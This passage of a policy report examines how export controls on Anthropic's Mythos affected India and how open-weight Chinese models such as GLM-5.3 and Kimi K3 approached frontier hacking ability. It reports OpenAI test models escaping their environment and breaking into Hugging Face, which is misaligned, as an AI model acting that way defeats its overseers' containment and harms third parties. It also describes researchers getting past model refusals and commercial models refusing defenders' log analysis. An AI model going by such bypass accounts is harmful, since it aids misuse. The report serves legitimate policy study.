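In April the technology lawyer Pranesh Prakash had already called India's pursuit of Mythos misguided. He argued in *The fear around Mythos is also self-serving AI hype* (2026) that a defence built on a proprietary American model would last only as long as American foreign policy allowed. Most successful attacks use known flaws that nobody has fixed, so a defender gains more from cheap models that can run continuously than from occasional use of the best one. He cited the security firm Aisle, which had reproduced many of the published Mythos findings with smaller open-weight models, and a paper in which a group of open-weight agents found ten previously unknown flaws in the Chrome browser.

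Reproducing a published discovery is easier than making it, because the searcher knows roughly where to look. The Chrome result does not have that weakness. Anthropic's own report that repairs had become the bottleneck also supports Prakash's point about priorities. These examples show that open models are useful to defenders, but they don't show that open models are as good as Mythos. They also weaken Prakash's dismissal of the danger, since an attacker can download the same models.

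Calls for independence grew after the June order. Aakrit Vaish, founder of the Indian AI venture platform Activate, said the order should change how everyone in the country thought about sovereign AI. But India had nothing comparable to replace the restricted models. According to TechRepublic's *India's Sovereign AI Push Runs Into US Model Access Limits* (2026), open-weight models could meet many commercial and government needs, particularly in local languages, but India had fewer proven domestic alternatives for frontier cybersecurity and advanced programming. The IndiaAI Mission's subsidised chips could not close that gap within months.

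Krishnan said that while the government waited, the IT ministry had begun testing critical code with other models that were about 60–70% as capable as Mythos. He said the ministry was also encouraging departments to set aside at least 15% of their IT budgets for cybersecurity. He did not explain how the ministry had arrived at the percentage. The cybersecurity spending may matter more than the testing, since a department without security staff could not repair the flaws any model found.

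### Did the order push firms towards open weights?

Restrictions on closed models could speed up the proliferation they are meant to slow if they lead users to adopt open-weight models instead. This is plausible because the June order gave every foreign customer a reason to want a model that nobody in another country can switch off.

The evidence that Indian companies switched to Chinese models is thin. Gupta reported that they were increasingly evaluating open-weight Chinese models such as GLM-5.2 and Qwen, but did not say how many had moved. Evaluating a model takes little work, but moving a working system to another model requires new performance tests, retraining and sometimes regulatory approval. Gupta's sources argued that this work would keep firms that had left American models from returning. It would also have discouraged firms from leaving during an interruption of less than three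 weeks.

Price is another explanation. Jaspreet Bindra of the consultancy AI&Beyond told Gupta that such models cost much less to run on Indian infrastructure and that firms could adapt them freely. Both were true before June, and Chaudhuri had observed in May that Indian developers cared about the opportunities in Chinese models, not the politics. Sarvam's decision to host Chinese models later in the year fits either explanation. Separating the two would require figures on which models Indian firms were using before and after 12 June.

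The two restrictions of 2026 also probably had different effects. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, no customer lost a working service. The order on Fable 5 took away, without notice, a product that people had already begun to use. Cromer (2026), in *U.S. Export Control Unpredictability*, traces India's hedging against American technology to this kind of unpredictability. A developer could therefore be strict about who gets a dangerous model without driving many users away, if the rules were clear in advance.

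Switching to Chinese weights would not end dependence either. In *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, Sharma (2026) argues that China gives the models away and sells the technology around them, as Huawei did with telecoms equipment. If a country fell out with Beijing, the models it had downloaded would keep working, but it might lose access to the cloud service or the next version.

### Proposals for dependable access

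Chaudhuri proposed a "trusted corridor" between India and the United States, a set of protocols that would let American firms legally share their most capable models with vetted Indian companies and officials. In return, India would give assurances, above all that nobody would use the access to copy the models. The two countries have made similar arrangements before, notably their 2005–2008 nuclear agreement, but only after years of effort and a push from the White House.

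The argument for the corridor rests on India's market. Chaudhuri pointed to $200 billion in investment commitments announced at the February summit, and warned that New Delhi might make business harder for American firms if they withheld their best models. Few other developing countries could make the same argument. A corridor would also leave the models on American servers, so Washington could still cut off access in a crisis.

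In September, Aman Thakker of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, suggested a more durable arrangement based on distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns from a larger "teacher". The Jamestown Foundation (2026) reports that American officials have accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. In *Distillation Under TRUST*, Thakker (2026) would permit distillation between trusted partners within an existing US–India technology initiative, partly to offer the Global South an alternative to Chinese open-weight models.

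An export order would cut off access through a corridor, but not a student model already running in India. The student would become outdated, though, so India would need permission to distil each new generation. The harder problem is whether the student should learn the teacher's hacking skills. If it did, someone in India would have to guard its weights and build safeguards around it, and publishing it would undo the original restriction. If the developers left those skills out, India would have a useful general model but still no substitute for Mythos. The proposal is also in tension with Chaudhuri's, because preventing distillation is one of the main assurances Washington would want.

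Under benefit-sharing, which researchers at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative have worked on, countries that cannot have a dangerous AI system would receive some of what it produces. In cybersecurity, that could mean repaired software, early warnings, or a vetted team that scans a country's critical code on request. Countries would in principle need no bargaining power to receive this help, and it would add little to proliferation. But a government would have to show its code to foreigners and would have no remedy if the help stopped. Someone would also have to decide whose systems to help first. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually run large cybersecurity projects like Glasswing. Such a body could reserve places for poorer countries if its members agreed to pay for them.

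Grigorian (2026) argues in *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* that public debt leaves most developing-country governments little room for expensive AI industrial policy, and that they would do better to help businesses use existing technology. A government that follows this advice will depend on other people's models and have less influence than India over the terms of access.

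Anthropic has since loosened the terms somewhat. In October it expanded its Cyber Verification Program, which lets security teams apply for one of three levels of access to its strongest models. By November the program included a newer version, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, with prices starting at $8 per million tokens (the units of text a model processes) of input and $40 per million of output, about a third of what Mythos Preview had cost. A power company in Kenya can now apply directly instead of waiting for its government to negotiate, but it still has to pass Anthropic's vetting and has no protection against another American order.

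## Near-frontier models anyone can download, June to December 2026

Anyone can download an open-weight model without passing a company's vetting, and no government can switch off the copy afterwards. On 16 June 2026, four days after the American export order on Anthropic's models, the Beijing company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2, probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed in July and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in August. Each release brought freely available models closer to the hacking skills that Anthropic had decided not to sell to the public.

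### How far behind the open models are

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the gap in July for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro on 70 short tasks in skills such as finding software flaws, attacking websites and cryptography, with five attempts at each task. Eighteen of the tasks suited people with a technical background but little security experience, and eight would normally need a specialist with ten years' practice. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models of February 2026, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. V4-Pro matched Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was released five months before V4-Pro.

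The institute also tested the models in "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attacker starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps in sequence, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. Overall it got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. From both kinds of test, AISI estimated the gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for most of 2025.

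The open models were also cheaper. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open models through other providers, so its real costs may have differed.

The simulated network has no active defenders or security software, and an attacker who sets off an alarm faces no penalty, so success there is weak evidence that a model could break into a well-guarded bank. On the other hand, AISI did not tune the open models for its tests and thinks it slightly underestimated them. It had few simulated networks and could not tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. The study did not cover biology. In April, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made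 one of the largest jumps AISI had seen, and the study left open whether open-weight models would soon do the same.

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot published the weights. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that K3 reached step 17 of the attack on average and completed the whole attack in one run out of ten. They concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it access. Many clinics and town halls have networks like that. But K3 did much worse on ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws from the Chrome browser's engine and tests how powerful an attack it can build from each. K3 never ran code of its choosing on the target, while the best closed models did so for 20 flaws on average.

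GLM-5.3 came much closer on that test. Z.ai reported a score of 54.4%, more than double GLM-5.2's, according to the newsletter article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. CAISI had measured Mythos Preview at 57.2% in July, but with its own set-up, so the comparison is rough. GLM-5.3 also came close to Mythos in Anthropic's tests, building working attacks in 12% of attempts compared with 14% for Mythos, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

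| Model | Weights published | Average step reached, out of 32 | ExploitBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 11 | 24% |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 17 | 32% |
| GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | – | 54% (Z.ai's own test) |
| Leading closed models in July | never | 28.5 | 57% (Mythos Preview) |

Open models still struggle more with long attacks. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular. That was Irregular's best result for an open model, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a similar test. This may help explain why estimates of the lag differ. The US standards agency NIST, CAISI's parent, put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading American systems, whereas Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a broader index compiled by Epoch AI.

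### Who gets the preparation window

The lag between closed models and open-weight ones determines how much time there is to prepare. Once an open-weight model matches a restricted closed one, the restrictions do very little to limit who can use those capabilities.

For Mythos Preview, the window lasted a little under five months, from Anthropic's announcement of the model on 7 April to Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3's weights around the end of August. In September, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) said that the models the company had expected in April "have now arrived".

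Most countries had less time than that. Project Glasswing admitted its first Indian organisations on 2 June, so they had about three months. A bank in Bangladesh or Nigeria that was never admitted had no head start on fixing its own software, and received only the updates that Glasswing's partners released for theirs. Admitting more countries early would help even if the lag stayed the same. Spending on ordinary security, which Britain's cyber agency recommends, would also help, because updates protect only the organisations that install them.

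### What the safeguards stop

In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even when testers used published tricks for getting around refusals. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved building an attack step by step without an obviously criminal purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models, though less often than other Chinese ones.

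The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports a starker result from the safety non-profit SaferAI. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology, while Anthropic's Opus 4.7 refused so many that SaferAI could not complete the hacking test. This is compatible with the earlier findings if GLM-5.2 mainly reacts to stated bad intentions, which a sensible attacker would leave out.

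Z.ai said it had added protections to GLM-5.3, but Fasano and colleagues got past them in 64% to 100% of attempts with simple techniques that failed against Claude. Anthropic sells a competing closed model and has an interest in this result, but Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks it was given. Closed models have weaknesses too, though their developers can repair them. The research group Far.ai found hundreds of universal ways around the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

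These tests all measure what someone can get from a model by asking. Because users can remove the refusals from a downloaded copy, CAISI treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

### The Hugging Face case

Refusals can also obstruct defenders. In July, OpenAI models that the company was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged. Hugging Face's security team first tried to use commercial AI models to work out what the intruder had done, but they refused to process the logs, which were full of real attack commands and malicious code. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, reports that the team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 logs.

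Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, concluded that defenders need the same capabilities as attackers and that "open-source is the fastest way to put them in everyone's hands". Henry Papadatos of SaferAI called this line of argument overstated. He said that attackers adapt faster and that a ransomware gang, for example, can change its tactics in a week while a hospital cannot. In his view, the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities".

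The case supports a narrower point than Delangue made. Hugging Face immediately needed a model that would read hostile material without refusing, but it didn't need one that could write new attacks as well as Mythos. A closed model could have done the same job if its developer had cleared the team in advance, and OpenAI did add Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme afterwards. But advance clearance only helps organisations that know they will need it and can get a foreign company's approval.

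Papadatos's hospital is a more typical victim than Hugging Face, which has engineers who work with such models every day. The weights of GLM-5.2 would do little for a small hospital's security unless someone there could run the model and act on its findings, but a criminal group with a few skilled members could start using it immediately.

### What a free download costs to run

GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters. Z.ai made it by training GLM-5.2 further, without changing the design. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 in a version that stores each parameter in one byte, so the weights take up about 753 gigabytes. Z.ai apparently offers customers the same version. The model uses only 40 billion parameters to produce each token, which keeps the amount of computation low, but the machine has to hold all 753 billion in memory.

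An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill more than nine H100s. These chips usually come in servers of eight, so a user would need two servers, or 16 chips. That would also leave room for the text the model is processing.

India's subsidised scheme lists the H100 at ₹139 an hour, or about ₹83 after a 40% subsidy. The calculation for 16 chips is:

- one hour: 16 × ₹83.4 = ₹1,334 (about $14)
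- 30 days without a break: ₹1,334 × 720 = ₹9.6 lakh, or ₹960,000 (about $10,300)
- a full year: ₹1,334 × 8,760 = ₹1.17 crore (about $126,000)

Without the subsidy, the year would cost ₹1.95 crore. These figures exclude the staff to run the system. A large bank could afford it easily, but a district hospital or a small university department probably could not. The 5,000 GPU-hours that the scheme approves automatically would last 13 days.

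An attacker may need the model only for a weekend, and 48 hours would cost about $3,300 even at the market price of ₹400.50 per chip per hour. The cost of running a large model is therefore a bigger obstacle to a public body that wants continuous protection than to a criminal preparing one attack. Smaller models reduce the cost for both. GLM-5.3 Flash, which Z.ai released under a permissive licence, has 320 billion parameters and would fit on one eight-chip server at the same precision.

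Public bodies could also share a copy. AISI estimated that a run of 100 million tokens on GLM-5.2 cost $46 through a hosted service, so the $10,300 for a month of private use would buy more than 220 such runs. A host in India or Kenya, similar to Sarvam's Token Factory, could serve dozens of agencies from the same machines. Subsidising that compute would make an open model more useful to defenders without making it more available to attackers, who can download it anyway. A commercial host might need permission from the model's Chinese developer, however. TechInformed notes that Moonshot requires certain businesses that sell access to Kimi K3 to sign a separate agreement, although organisations may use it internally without one.

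### Delays, filters and tiers

Developers have options between publishing everything and nothing. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, it held back the weights for two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards. In the meantime, selected security partners could use it in controlled environments, and the company offered to scan open-source projects for flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Z.ai said its models had found more than 2,400 flaws, including some in the Linux kernel, and that over 1,000 were critical or high-severity.

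The delay gave outside testers a chance to find problems and software maintainers a short head start. It also showed that a company can launch a model commercially and still wait to release the weights, which it cannot undo. But two weeks is very little time to repair widely used software, and Glasswing's partners had already found flaws faster than anyone could fix them. Z.ai acknowledged that once the weights were public, it would lose control over how people modified or used the model. Baptista and Chen report that the new protections included systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. Someone who downloads the weights can leave those systems out.

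Z.ai made a good case for publishing GLM-5.3, arguing that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools, which a few closed-model companies otherwise control. But when Z.ai trained the model to find flaws, its ability to exploit them also rose sharply. Three days after the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with such skills would probably speed up attacks considerably. OpenAI competes with Z.ai, and OpenAI's own models had just broken into Hugging Face.

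In October Moonshot removed hacking-related material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro before a planned open release (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, the filtered model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the precautions. The earlier K3 had scored 33.3% (Constantin, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, 2026). Filtering therefore removed less than a fifth of the improvement over K3, perhaps because hacking draws heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot kept.

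Moonshot said it did not want to release weights that would be better at hacking than any existing model. K3.1 Pro added little marginal risk as measured by the same test, but only because DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash had already scored 85.7% on it.

The Brussels-based Centre for Future Generations sets out a more restrictive approach, tiered release, in *Beyond the Binary*, a report written in July 2025. National AI safety institutes would develop tests and thresholds for particular threats. Anyone could still download most models. If a model exceeded a threshold but had clear scientific value, only verified researchers could download its weights, much as approved scientists obtain medical data from the UK Biobank. Others could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them access to the weights.

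The sandbox is safer than verified downloads because its operator can close it. Verified downloads depend on every recipient keeping the files secure, and a single leak would amount to a full public release. Licence terms offer little protection. Meta's forbade military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models anyway. Tiered access could also reproduce the inequality that open weights are supposed to reduce. If "verified" came to mean employed by a well-known university, a capable researcher in Dakar might lose access that she has today. Governments could avoid some of this by letting regional institutions vet users and by paying for sandboxes that their researchers can use. The centre concedes that some future models might be unsafe to release at any tier, which would leave most of the world without them.

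Tiers also need broad participation. Z.ai and Moonshot chose their own precautions, and a developer that wanted more users could skip them.

### Washington, Beijing and the BRICS offer

American politicians disagree about whether to restrict open weights. By August the Trump administration appeared to be considering rules for them, according to Axios, although its voluntary model review scheme reportedly covered only closed models. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, took the Hugging Face case as proof that American companies should loosen their safeguards. Sherman (2026) argued against sorting models by country of origin in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, because a ban on Chinese models would have stopped an American company from using the Chinese model that helped it.

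Sherman accepts that Chinese models could contain back doors. A narrower ban, covering only government work and sensitive infrastructure, might reduce that risk in American systems, but it would not take the weights away from attackers. If American companies published more open models, the Global South would gain another supplier, but the number of capable models that nobody can recall would also grow.

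China has made open-source AI part of its diplomacy. Xi Jinping promoted it to the other members of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, at the summit India hosted in September. Hindustan Times' *Xi's open-source AI pitch* (2026) contrasted this with the path between the US and China that India had proposed at its AI summit in February. The Chinese offer appeals to poorer countries because the models already exist and are free to download.

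In October, however, Beijing proposed rules that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict exports of AI tools for finding software flaws, citing the danger to critical infrastructure and government systems. If the final rules covered published weights, Chinese developers might have to withhold their strongest models from the countries Xi was courting, though those countries would keep the copies they already had.
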